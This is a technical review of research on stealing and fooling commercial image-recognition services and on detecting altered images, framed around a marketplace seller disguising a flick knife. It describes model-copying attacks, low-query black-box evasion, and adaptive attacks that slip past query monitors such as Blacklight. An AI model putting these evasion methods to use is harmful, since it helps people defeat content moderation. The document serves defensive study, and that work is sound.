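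Raj and Varma's thief used ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer. When the target also used ViT-L/16 and sorted small pictures into ten classes, the copy's answers matched the target's 94.28% of the time. Agreement was only 73.20% when the target was ResNet-18, an older and smaller design. They conclude that foundation models may be a poor choice for commercial services because they are easier to steal.

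Agreement is a slightly misleading measure here because the copy of the ResNet-18 target was more accurate than the target itself, at 82.97% against 80.74%. Some of the disagreement must come from the target's mistakes that the copy did not reproduce, which would hardly matter to a thief who wants good labels. On the tasks with more classes, the copies lost about 30 points of accuracy, which would make them worth little to a buyer. The ViT-L/16 target scored 87.39% on 67 kinds of indoor scene and its copy scored 59.03%. On 256 kinds of object, the figures were 94.13% and 62.83%.

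A thief could buy more queries, and a million would cost $1,000 on AWS, which is little compared with the cost of training a commercial model. There is evidence that people will copy models on a large scale. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, cite Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign against its language model Claude, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts produced over 16 million exchanges. An image tagger is presumably a less tempting target, especially when anyone can download a capable public model such as SigLIP.

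### Making a copy worse without closing the interface

A provider can also keep selling answers while trying to make copies of its model less accurate. D-ADD, a defence by Mei and colleagues, does this by giving random labels to suspected thieves. In the paper's tests without the defence, copies of a ten-class image model reached 87.11% accuracy when the thief received probabilities and 89.01% in a different attack that used hard labels. With D-ADD, they fell to 12.42% and 10.24%, barely better than guessing. Ordinary users lost little accuracy, though the paper is inconsistent about the amount. The text gives the worst loss as below 0.1%, while the results show one model falling from 74.53% to 74.16%.

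Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could spread queries over many accounts, but they consider this expensive because the attacks they discuss need millions of queries and therefore thousands of accounts. Raj and Varma's thief needed only 5,000 queries and might manage with a few hundred accounts. The campaign against Claude suggests that even thousands of accounts would not much hinder a determined organisation.

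D-ADD also assumes that thieves have few pictures resembling the training data. Mei and colleagues argue that anyone with enough such pictures could train a comparable model without stealing one. But a rival marketplace may have millions of suitable product photographs and lack only the labels, which the provider sells.

Ullah and Khojasteh make the opposite assumption, that the thief has plenty of suitable pictures without labels. Their method, ADS-C, adjusts the probabilities that the service returns. Let p_j be the model's probability for class j. The provider uses a small stand-in for the thief's copy to estimate Δ_j, the harm the copy would suffer from learning that class j is more likely for this picture. The service then returns probabilities proportional to

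p_j · exp(λΔ_j),

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If λ is too large, the wrong class comes out on top and honest customers suffer. The top class t keeps its place as long as

λ < (ln p_t − ln p_j) / (Δ_j − Δ_t)

for every class j with Δ_j greater than Δ_t. ADS-C works out the limit separately for each picture and stays within it, so the top label never changes. In tests on three image datasets, copies trained on the altered probabilities lost 13.3, 17.4 and 29.6 percentage points of accuracy. An earlier version without the limit could match this damage only by reducing the provider's own accuracy by 22.2, 27.5 and 32.9 points respectively.

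Ullah and Khojasteh say that legitimate users lose nothing, which is true only of users who read just the top label. Suppose the model gives an unaltered photograph 90% for "knife", 9% for "bottle opener" and 1% for everything else, and that Δ is higher by 2 for "bottle opener" than for the other classes. The limit on λ is then about 1.15. At a strength of 1.1, the service would return roughly 52% for "knife" and 47% for "bottle opener". If the marketplace held photographs only when a banned label scored at least 80%, the knife would now go on sale. A detector that treats similar scores for two labels as suspicious would also raise a false alarm on this unaltered photograph.

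Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the method does not protect against a thief who ignores the probabilities and trains on the top label. On two of the datasets, such a thief's copy was 17.1 and 29.7 points better than one trained on the altered probabilities. Neither D-ADD nor ADS-C therefore claims to stop someone who has suitable photographs and hard labels.

Providers are right to worry about copying, at least where a model performs a narrow task. It is less clear how much they should worry about general tagging, because none of these experiments copied a service with thousands of labels. All of this copying happens through the interface that providers already sell, so withholding the weights from a detection company does not prevent it. Withholding them does protect against a leak, which would immediately give somebody the exact model and make it easier for sellers to prepare pictures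 that fool it.

### Access for a defender who is not the public

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors of AI systems could see confidential material without making it public, as accountants and nuclear inspectors do. They object to audits based on queries alone because a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are no others. Queries also do not let an auditor study parts of a system separately, such as a filter in front of the model. And a developer who knows which tests are coming can adjust the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

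*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Queries carry fewer of the risks that come with stronger access, and they show how the system behaves in use. The second advantage matters for the marketplace because a detection company with the weights could still predict the wrong label for a file if it did not know how the provider rescales uploads. A query would return the label the marketplace will actually get.

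Some arrangements give an auditor more than query access without full disclosure. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for cases where an auditor can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They also describe a system in which auditors have complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop tests on them, and then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. Other arrangements rely on guarded rooms at the developer's premises or on contracts.

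Their proposals are for audits, where an auditor can spend a month on a model before writing a report. But the detection company has to judge each photograph before the marketplace publishes it, so some arrangements suit it much better than others.

| Arrangement | What the detection company gets | Main risk for the provider | Could it check every photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Results of internal computations, but no copy of the weights | Results that together reveal the weights | Yes, if it is fast enough |
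| Tests developed on a mock model | Full view of the mock, and results from the real model | Results that reveal too much | Yes, if the provider keeps the code running |
| Secure room at the provider | Full view of the model during the visit | What visitors remember or take away | No, but it could help design a detection method |
| Model shared under a confidentiality agreement | Its own copy of the model | A leak that is hard to trace | Yes |
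| Secure hardware at the customer's premises | The same answers as through the cloud | Flaws in the hardware | Yes |
| Check run by the provider | A flag or a suspicion score | Attackers who buy the check to practise against it | Yes |

A confidentiality agreement is the simplest of these to arrange. Casper and colleagues point to finance, where auditors work under non-disclosure clauses, common professional standards and legal rules against conflicts of interest. They suggest that such controls could make an auditor no riskier than an employee, and note that AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers anyway. But they doubt whether, without a legal framework, a laboratory could enforce its rules on outsiders as well as on its own staff. Even if its contract made it liable, a small detection company could not pay for the loss of a model worth millions.

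Sending the detector internal features for each photograph may reveal information about the model's weights, even though the weights themselves are not shared. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as products of weights and activations, could allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. They therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection. Raj and Varma describe image encoders that return rich features as highly vulnerable to theft, unlike services that return labels.

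*MLCapsule* uses secure hardware to run the provider's model on the customer's machine, in an isolated part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the program in the isolated part can decrypt them. The customer's pictures therefore stay on the machine, while the provider keeps the weights secret and can still charge by the query. The security definition requires that any attack on the local version also be possible through an ordinary server interface. This protects the provider, but a detector on the customer's machine would still learn only what it could learn from queries.

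The detection company could probably also place its own code in the same hardware's isolated area, where it could read internal features and send out only a flag. Both companies would then have to trust the hardware. *MLCapsule* says nobody should use its prototype's version of Intel's SGX in practice, because researchers had published a devastating attack on it. It expects later hardware to provide the security its design needs.

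The provider could also run the detection company's code on its own servers. This would work for every photograph and keep the weights there, but the detection company would have to give its proprietary method to a firm that might later sell a detector of its own. If the provider writes and runs the check itself, neither company has to share anything, but the marketplace no longer has an independent detector.

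Providers have several reasons to refuse these arrangements. A leak could expose trade secrets and help people misuse the model. Secure access takes money and staff to build, and Casper and colleagues consider how to design a flexible and safe interface an unsolved research problem. Some providers also deny that outsiders need to look inside. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated and add that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. Outsiders with a better view of the model would presumably find more to criticise.

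The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets market surveillance authorities obtain the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A private detection company has no such power, and a tool that looks for flick knives in sellers' photographs is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway. The company would have to negotiate access, and few providers would build a secure room or review an outsider's code when the client is a marketplace that spends about $1,000 a month on labels.

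## What an adversary can know and do

Keeping the weights private restricts the detection company more than the seller with the flick knife. The company must judge every incoming photograph within seconds and for very little money. The seller needs only one altered photograph that the service misclassifies, and can spend a week preparing it. The difficulty depends on what the seller knows about the target model and, separately, about any detection method in use.

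### Two kinds of knowledge

An adversary may know nothing about the target model, be able to query it, have a surrogate model to practise on, or have the target model itself. An adversary with a surrogate may also be able to query the target. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks that lack the target's gradients into query-only attacks, transfer-only attacks and attacks that combine the two. A transfer attack prepares an image that fools the surrogate, in the hope that it will also fool the target.

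*RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) distinguishes two adversaries by their knowledge of the detection method. A static adversary does not know that the method exists, while an adaptive one knows about it and its internal parameters. This leaves out what is probably the most common case for the marketplace, a seller whose listings keep disappearing and who guesses that something checks the photographs without knowing how it works. It therefore helps to use three levels: unaware, aware (the adversary knows or suspects that a method is in use but lacks its settings) and fully informed. The term "adaptive adversary" usually covers anyone who designs images with a defence in mind, whether or not they know its settings.

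Published threat models differ considerably on these two scales. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, assume an adversary who does not even know which labels the service can return. The adversary in Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), *How stealthy is stealthy?*, receives confidence scores, has a surrogate and tries to avoid automatic detection without targeting a particular method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, use only the top label. They ignore detection when they test commercial services, but adapt their attack in a separate test against Blacklight, a monitor that looks for runs of similar queries. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, consider an attacker who suspects such a monitor and hides attack queries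 among harmless ones.

| Knowledge of the target model | Unaware of any detection method | Aware of one, without its settings | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Phishers who blur or crop their pages | – | – |
| Queries | Hosseini and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Liu and colleagues on commercial services | Liu and colleagues against Blacklight; Eykholt and colleagues, attacker with scores | – |
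| Surrogate, with or without queries | Wang and colleagues | Panebianco and colleagues | – |
| Full | Eniser and colleagues, static adversary | Eykholt and colleagues, attacker with gradients | Eniser and colleagues, adaptive adversary |

The phishers in the top row come from Apruzzese and colleagues' study of a working detector for fraudulent web pages. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the study found a few adversarial pages, but none used a published attack. The phishers relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling instead.

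The empty cells in the right-hand column deserve more attention. If the detection company ran a published method with its default settings, a seller could know the detector completely but still have only query access to the provider's model. An extended version of RAID offers some protection by randomly picking one detection classifier from a pool for each image, so a seller who knows the whole pool still cannot tell which one will be used. But RAID could not serve as the marketplace's detector, because it reads the target model's internal features.

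### Why hidden weights do not stop attacks

One can think of all possible images as points in a space, which the target model divides into regions with different labels. An adversary wants to push a picture over the nearest border with as small a change as possible. Someone with the weights can calculate the best direction, while anyone else has to estimate it. If the border is roughly flat near the picture, the distance to it in a given direction is, as Liu and colleagues show,

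r = R / cos θ,

where R is the shortest distance to the border and θ the angle between the chosen direction and the best one. A direction that is wrong by 60 degrees needs a change only twice as large. An adversary can therefore estimate the direction rather badly and still succeed, if the limit on visible change leaves some room.

Queries make that estimate possible. Each label shows which side of the border a picture is on, and confidence scores also give some idea of how close it is. Blind guessing would be hopeless all the same. For a picture with d colour values, Liu and colleagues prove that an adversary who tries m random directions will find one with cos θ of at least ζ, with probability 1 − δ or better, if

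m ≥ −(ln δ) · exp(Cdζ²),

where C is a constant no smaller than 1. A tiny colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. With C = 1, an even chance of reaching cos θ = 0.1 would take about 15 trillion directions. (The paper prints this as 1.5 to the power of 13, which would be under 200; it evidently means 1.5 × 10¹³.)

Real attacks need far fewer queries because the adversary already knows a good deal about image models. These models respond to coarse and fine detail in fairly regular ways, which the adversary can study on other models without querying the target. The adversary also does not need great precision. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the adversary had worked out only whether to raise or lower the most influential 20–30% of the colour values.

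Transfer attacks work because models that have learned similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. How often an altered image also fools the target depends on how closely the surrogate's gradients match the target's. Wang and colleagues tested three transfer-only attacks on four research models, using 1,000 images and changing each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. Success rates ranged from 3.8% against a Vision Transformer to 48.4% against VGG19, an older design.

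Hiding the weights gives real protection against an adversary who never queries the model. One of the three attacks fooled ResNet-50 on 8.0% of images when its surrogate had a different design, but on 94.9% when the surrogate was ResNet-50 itself. Queries weaken that protection. GreedyPixel, which combines a surrogate with queries, fooled the same network on 60.0% of images within 20,000 queries and on 99.9% within 400,000.

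### One success against every image

Suppose a detection method catches 95% of altered photographs and the seller's attempts are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets past the detector is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which exceeds one half at the 14th attempt. Real attempts are not independent. A method that catches one version of a photograph will probably catch a near copy, though the seller may also learn something from each failure. The detector cannot simply become stricter, because it judges every photograph and would raise more false alarms on the unaltered ones.

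Researchers often say that a defence must work "for all" inputs, while an attacker only has to show that "there exists" one that succeeds. Eykholt and colleagues object that this ignores the constraints an attacker faces in a real system. A defender who sees the queries can have the advantage while the seller is still experimenting. If a provider had a 5% chance of noticing each suspicious query, it would notice at least one query in 92% of attacks that took 50 queries and in 64% of attacks that took 20.

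If the seller experiments elsewhere, the marketplace's detector receives only the finished photograph, once, and must classify it without any data from those experiments.

### Tests on commercial services

In one of the earliest and crudest tests, in April 2017, Hosseini and colleagues added random impulse noise to pictures and submitted them to the demonstration website for Google's Cloud Vision. Impulse noise changes a share of the colour values, called the noise density, to the darkest or brightest value possible. They counted a success only when the service returned completely different labels. For 100 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, this took an average density of 14.25%, and a density of 35% always worked. For 40 portraits, stopping the service from finding the face took an average density of 23.8%.

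People could still recognise the objects, but they would notice the noise. The noise density applies to each of a pixel's three colour values separately, so a density of 14.25% changes about 37% of pixels. Filtering out the noise mostly restored the original labels, and a customer could have done this before calling the service. The test took few queries, with at most seven noisy versions of any ImageNet picture.

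Subtler changes required many queries at first. In 2018, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the boundary attack, which uses only the top label, and tried it on commercial models from Clarifai. Li and colleagues cite it among attacks on cloud classifiers that took hundreds of thousands of queries.

A 2019 study of five platforms stayed within the providers' free allowances. It covered moderation services for violence, pornography and politicians' faces on Baidu, Google, Alibaba, AWS and Azure. Ordinary image processing, such as adding noise or changing brightness, succeeded 100% of the time in all ten reported results. Success varied widely for more selective changes. An attack on single pixels succeeded 96% of the time against Baidu's check for politicians and 8% of the time against Google's check for violence.

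According to the abstract, attacks that first locate the main subject of the picture succeeded more than 90% of the time, but only two of the 16 success rates in the detailed results for the two attacks of this kind are above 90%. A single success rate for "cloud services" would also hide most of the variation in these results. For example, the pornography checks at Baidu and Alibaba resisted best, and attacks other than ordinary image processing succeeded against them between 12% and 46% of the time.

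Wang and colleagues tested GreedyPixel on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, using ImageNet pictures and at most 400 queries per picture. It altered at most 50 pixels in each picture, under 0.1% of the total, but could change each pixel by any amount. Confidence in the correct label fell, sometimes to zero. They report these falls rather than a success rate, and for the marketplace a fall matters only if it takes the label below the threshold for holding a photograph. In a separate study, 30 participants judged 20 of 50 ImageNet pictures with no limit on the change to each pixel to be indistinguishable from the originals. When each colour value could change by at most 4, the figure was 49 of 50.

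A picture that fools the service when the seller submits it directly may no longer fool it after the marketplace has compressed it. Panebianco and colleagues measured this on a stand-in for a commercial service, a ResNet152V2 network that they ran themselves. They used 150 samples for each of four attacks that tried to make the network classify a cat as a dog. After JPEG compression, the network's confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05 for only 18.67% of the images from their own attack. For three older attacks, the share was between 1.33% and 15.33%. The 0.05 limit is strict, and confidence fell by less than 0.3 for 89.33% of the images from their own attack. Still, a success rate measured by submitting pictures directly probably overstates what the seller could achieve through the marketplace.

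The lowest query counts come from Liu and colleagues, who tested four commercial labelling services in a study from January 2026. They drew pictures at random from ImageNet and compared their method with ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their other tests. These are the results when no colour value could change by more than 5% of its full range, for the version of their method that adjusts itself to each picture:

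| Service | ADBA: success rate | ADBA: average queries | New method: success rate | New method: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a reduction from tens or hundreds of queries to 10–20. "Hundreds" is an overstatement, since only one of ADBA's averages is above 100. The improvement in success rates is more striking. The query averages count only successful attacks, so ADBA's average of 26 on Tencent covers only the third of pictures on which it succeeded, which were presumably the easier ones.

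With the permitted change doubled to 10%, the new method succeeded on 97–100% of pictures with an average of 16 queries. Changes of this size may be visible. If every colour value moved by the full 5%, the peak signal-to-noise ratio would be about 26 decibels. At 10% it would be 20, the bottom of the range usually considered acceptable. The attacks were also untargeted, so some of the new labels might still be ones a marketplace bans.

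### How realistic is free probing?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples assumes unrealistically capable attackers. Papers commonly assume that an attacker can query a model without limit while its operator does nothing. Real operators keep logs, limit requests and suspend accounts. Eykholt and colleagues compare these measures to a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They counted 21 papers on query-based attacks and only four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023, and they think unrealistic assumptions about attackers partly explain the difference. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand an adversary who knows everything about it, even when nobody can explain how the adversary would have learned it.

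Their main example is an attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has the detection model and knows 30% of a week's access records, or about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician working all seven days would see about 140. Somebody with the necessary access would probably be on the hospital's IT staff and could bypass the software.

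They also measured how many queries an attack takes. On a small image model, a well-known attack that uses confidence scores averaged 63 queries over 100 trials, and 72 when the model had been trained against adversarial examples. Successive queries were very similar, which should make them easy to notice. An attack with full access to the gradients averaged about seven queries. The average of seven applies only if the attacker computes gradients on a system the defender can watch. An attacker with a copy of the model would send the defender no queries until the attack was ready.

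The criticism is strongest against threat models in the bottom row of the grid, where the adversary has the whole model and nobody explains how they got it. The seller needs only an account with the provider, not a leak or an accomplice. Eykholt and colleagues accept that query-only access is a reasonable assumption where a service has to return classifications to its users, and cloud image recognition is such a service.

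The fall in query counts has also weakened the argument about unlimited probing. A subtle change that took hundreds of thousands of queries in 2018 took a few thousand in 2019 and about 20 in 2026. These studies used different pictures, services and limits on visible change, so their counts are only roughly comparable. Hosseini and colleagues needed at most seven noisy versions in 2017, but only because they allowed very visible noise. Microsoft's free tier allows 20 queries in a single minute, and Google's 1,000 free label requests a month would be enough for 50 such attacks. A rate limit low enough to stop such an attack would also stop ordinary customers.

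Monitoring can still catch short attacks, but an adversary who knows about it can make detection harder. In Liu and colleagues' test, the monitor Blacklight detected the standard versions of their attack about three-quarters of the time and the adapted versions never. The adapted versions succeeded on 41–43% of pictures within 100 queries. Such attacks usually do better within that limit when there is no monitor, so Blacklight still had some effect.

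An attack that sends no queries leaves the provider nothing to monitor. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that the model itself has to be robust if the attacker already has a suitable image, and that monitoring cannot prevent somebody from training a surrogate on answers to harmless queries and then working offline. The seller may need only one photograph to get through, so even the low success rates that Wang and colleagues measured for transfer-only attacks may be enough. The best of the three attacks on the Vision Transformer succeeded with 9% of photographs. At that rate, a seller with eight different pictures of the knife would have a 53% chance that at least one worked, if the results were independent.

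Account controls are more useful to the marketplace, because it can see which seller uploaded each picture. A seller who uploads eight altered pictures of knives and has seven of them held will attract attention. Eykholt and colleagues make a similar point about "bad queries", which are worse for the attacker than other queries because they trigger a defence. They cite attacks designed to be stealthy that still made a few hundred bad queries. The marketplace could close an account long before it reached that number, but closing accounts would not stop a photograph that worked the first time.

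For the marketplace, then, a sensible adversary to plan for has a surrogate, can make a few dozen queries through their own account with the provider, and suspects that something checks the pictures. Planning for unlimited queries as well would show how a defence fails at the extreme, but we would learn little about this seller from a single figure for that case. Liu and colleagues' results are much more informative because they cover a range of query budgets. On 200 ImageNet pictures, a version of their attack with fixed settings fooled ResNet-50 20.5% of the time within five queries, 51.5% within 50 and 95.5% within 1,000.

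## Detecting adversarial images from the service's answers alone

To detect the seller's altered photograph of a knife, the detection company has only that photograph, the service's answer and enough money for perhaps a few more queries. Most published detection methods need more than this.

### Methods that need the inside of the model

Many detection methods read the activations of a neural network's layers, the internal features described earlier, because an altered picture can change the label only by changing some of them. NIC, a 2019 method, learns which activations normally occur in each layer and which normally follow from one layer to the next, then flags pictures that break the pattern. The detection company cannot see activations, so it cannot use NIC.

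*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) lists other methods with the same problem. Some read activations, and some retrain the classifier, for instance to add a class for adversarial images. The list also includes, under "full access", a method that uses the classifier's confidence scores. Anyone can buy such scores from a cloud service, so the list doesn't reliably show which methods the detection company could run.

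The company may lose less from this restriction than one would expect. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, tested three detectors that depend on activations, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one (50% for guessing). The strongest detector reached 89.02% against images prepared on the target model, but only 54.78% to 79.69% against images prepared on other models, as the seller's would be.

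As an outsider, the company still has four options. It can compare the service's answers for altered copies of the photograph, compare the service with a surrogate, use a separate vision model, or examine the image without any query.

### Comparing answers for altered copies

An adversarial image often lies just past the border between two labels. A slight blur or shift may push it back, while an ordinary picture of a clear object is usually further from any border and keeps its label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation* built a detection method on this difference in 2018. The basic procedure has four steps:

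1. Make k altered copies of the photograph x, using changes t₁ to t_k that leave the object easy to recognise.
2. Send the original and all the copies to the service, which takes k + 1 queries.
3. Calculate a suspicion score from the answers.
4. Flag the photograph if the score is above a threshold τ.

With hard labels, the simplest score is the share of copies that receive a different label from the original:

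s(x) = (number of copies with F(tᵢ(x)) ≠ F(x)) / k.

If the service returns confidence values, the company can also measure how much they change. Let c(x) be the confidence in the original's top label, and let cᵢ be the confidence in that label for copy i, or zero if the service doesn't list the label for that copy. The average of |c(x) − cᵢ| over all copies is a finer score than s(x).

Suppose the service labels the flick knife a bottle opener but labels 11 of its 19 copies "knife" or "blade". The score s(x) is 0.58. A photograph of a real bottle opener might change label in 2 of its 19 copies, for a score of 0.11. Any threshold between the two scores would separate the images.

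The company can set the threshold without seeing any adversarial images. It scores past photographs that people have checked and picks the value that only 1% of them exceed. With only 1,000 photographs, ten lie above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%. With hard labels, 19 copies allow only 20 possible values of s(x), so there may be no threshold that gives a rate close to 1%.

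The marketplace could also ignore most label changes, such as "spaniel" becoming "dog", and flag an image only when the service returns an allowed label for the original but a banned label for several copies. This should produce fewer false alarms, though it would miss an altered image of a knife whose copies are all labeled as other harmless objects.

Many published versions replace the simple threshold with a trained classifier. A 2020 method used 19 transformations and had a reported true-positive rate of about 98% and a false-positive rate under 1%. Its classifier takes the model's class probabilities as input and is trained on images made by known attacks. But the detection company would have only a few scores per picture and would have to guess which attacks its sellers use.

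Detection rates can fall sharply when the attack changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) retested Feature Squeezing, an older method that compares the model's predictions before and after operations such as smoothing the picture or reducing its range of colours. On CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 3.04%, the method caught 96.05% and 93.86% of images from two attacks that look for a very small change, but at most 3.16% of images from three attacks that could change every colour value by 10% to 30% of its range. A likely reason is that these images lie so far past the border that a little smoothing does not bring them back. The weakness may be smaller than these results suggest, because the original Feature Squeezing paper reported an average of 83.6% for attacks of this kind, which Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce.

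This weakness is still a problem for the marketplace, because reviewers never see most of the photographs and a buyer who wants a flick knife will presumably accept a grainy picture of one.

Ordinary photographs may also cause more false alarms than laboratory tests suggest. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) reports that changes such as noise and rotation can mislead commercial services, so a clean picture's label may well change between copies too.

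### Comparing the service with a surrogate

A surrogate gives the company a second opinion without sending 19 more pictures. Feldsar and colleagues trained simple models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, to imitate a neural network's answers. They assumed that changes designed to fool the network would affect these models differently. From this they built three tests:

- Prediction Deviation flags an image if the network and the surrogate choose different labels.
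- Distance Deviation adds up the differences between their probabilities for every class. The total runs from 0, when they agree exactly, to 2, when each is certain of a different class.
- Confidence Drop flags an image if the surrogate is less confident than it normally is on clean images.

Prediction Deviation needs only a hard label from the target model, while Distance Deviation needs all the probabilities. Feldsar and colleagues gave the surrogate the raw pixels, a summary of the edges in the picture, or the target model's activations. An outsider can use only the first two.

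They tested seven types of attack in 23 settings on networks they ran themselves, and compared their tests with four older methods. This table gives the share of successful adversarial images each method caught, with its false-positive rate in brackets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Method | What it compares or examines | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
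|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | Predictions for the image and altered copies | 97.09% (3.02%) | 62.41% (4.45%) | 39.15% (3.04%) |
| MagNet | Probabilities for the image and a rebuilt copy | 100.00% (5.32%) | 91.67% (7.27%) | 79.36% (7.29%) |
| PixelDefend | The image alone | 98.38% (5.04%) | 64.75% (5.93%) | 40.62% (5.47%) |
| Subset Scanning | Activations | 96.14% (4.60%) | 79.83% (4.90%) | 58.86% (4.86%) |
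| Prediction Deviation | Labels from the network and surrogates | 91.35% (2.45%) | 88.93% (6.53%) | 75.52% (4.10%), using activations |

Every method did worse on colour photographs than on digits. On both the clothes and the photographs, Subset Scanning did worse than MagNet, even though only Subset Scanning reads activations. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, and checks whether the target model's output differs between the original picture and the rebuilt copy. Comparing the picture with this altered copy takes only two queries but requires the full list of probabilities.

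Prediction Deviation's last result, on CIFAR-10, relies on activations, which the detection company cannot see. Surrogates given only pixels or edges were so inaccurate that Feldsar and colleagues did not use them. The best combination of their tests caught 98.26% of the adversarial photographs with a false-positive rate of 4.71%, but it also needed activations. The evidence that this approach works from answers alone comes from images of digits and clothes.

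A better surrogate would not necessarily solve the problem. The surrogate has to agree with the service on ordinary photographs and disagree with it on adversarial ones. In Raj and Varma's experiments on copying models, the closest copy matched its target 94.28% of the time. If the company used such a copy for Prediction Deviation, the detector would flag 5.72% of ordinary photographs, or about 57,000 in a month with a million photographs. Making the surrogate more like the target would reduce that number, but an image that fools one would then be more likely to fool both. Training a surrogate may also breach the provider's contract.

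The settings for the older methods also matter. Feldsar and colleagues tuned every older method except PixelDefend, which needs no attack examples, on examples of all the attacks in the test. When they tuned MagNet on a single attack instead, its detection rate for one attack on the clothing pictures was either 100% or zero, depending on which attack they had tuned it on.

### Using a separate vision model

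The company can avoid copying the service by starting from a model that someone else has trained and released. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP-style models, which measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. Its detector compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

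The detector then summarises the responses in 43 numbers. These include how strongly each group of phrases matches, whether related phrases match to a similar degree, and how far the pattern is from that of clean images. It also applies three weak changes to the image, such as a small shift or a mild blur, and measures how much the responses change. A small neural network, trained on clean and adversarial examples, turns the 43 numbers into a suspicion score.

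Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three models on three research collections against five attacks. When they trained a separate detector for each attack, the AUC was above 95% in 41 of the 45 combinations and never below 91%. Detectors trained on one attack and tested on the other four scored between 90.13% and 99.81%. This is encouraging for a company that does not know which attacks its sellers will use, although all five attacks used the target model's gradients.

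An AUC above 95% can still leave many adversarial images undetected at a useful threshold. On CIFAR-10, a detector with an AUC of 98.70% caught 92.85% of adversarial images when it also flagged 5% of clean ones. A rough conversion is possible if the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images both follow bell curves of equal width. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate is then

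Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33).

For a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula uses 1.64 instead of 2.33 and predicts that the detector would catch 93.4% of adversarial images, close to the measured figure. For a rate of 1%, it predicts that the same detector would catch about 79%.

The weak changes to the picture mattered here too. Without them, the detector caught 86.55% of the adversarial images at the 5% rate. The least demanding test, which used only the target model's highest confidence value, was much less consistent. Its AUC ranged from 58.27% to 99.98%, though it beat the full detector in six of 15 combinations on one collection.

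The full detector needs the picture and an open model, and makes no calls to the provider. But in every test it read the same model that the attack targeted. The detection company would be checking CLIP for traces of an attack on Amazon's model, and if the altered knife picture has no effect on CLIP, CLIP's responses may look normal. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test this case or any commercial service.

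If CLIP still recognises the knife, the company can use a simpler method. It can check each photograph for banned goods with CLIP and flag those for which CLIP and the service give different answers. The seller would then need an image that both models misclassify. As with any surrogate, the number of false alarms would depend on how often the two models' answers differ on ordinary photographs, which the company would have to measure on the marketplace's own listings.

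### Examining the image without any query

Moitra and colleagues go further and use no information about the classifier. Their detector is a three-layer network with about 5,900 parameters. It is trained to produce small numbers in its last layer for natural pictures and large ones for adversarial pictures, and the average size of these numbers is the suspicion score. The adversarial pictures used in training come from a different model than the one being protected. They set the threshold so that 5% of a sample of 200 natural pictures exceed it.

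The detector needs suitable training pictures, but not the target's full training set. It did about as well with 40% of the dataset as with all of it. A detector trained on one research collection also worked on others once it had 200 pictures from the new collection to set its threshold. The marketplace could easily supply past listings for this.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Moitra and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.98 for several attacks, 0.79 for others and 0.5 for one that makes very small changes. These figures are hard to compare with those of other studies because they vary with the choice of threshold, whereas a true AUC covers all thresholds. Most of them match the average of two rates at a single threshold: the share of adversarial images flagged and the share of clean images passed. If they were calculated that way, 0.79 means that the detector caught about 63% of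 adversarial images while flagging 5% of clean ones, and 0.5 means that it caught about 5%, no better than chance.

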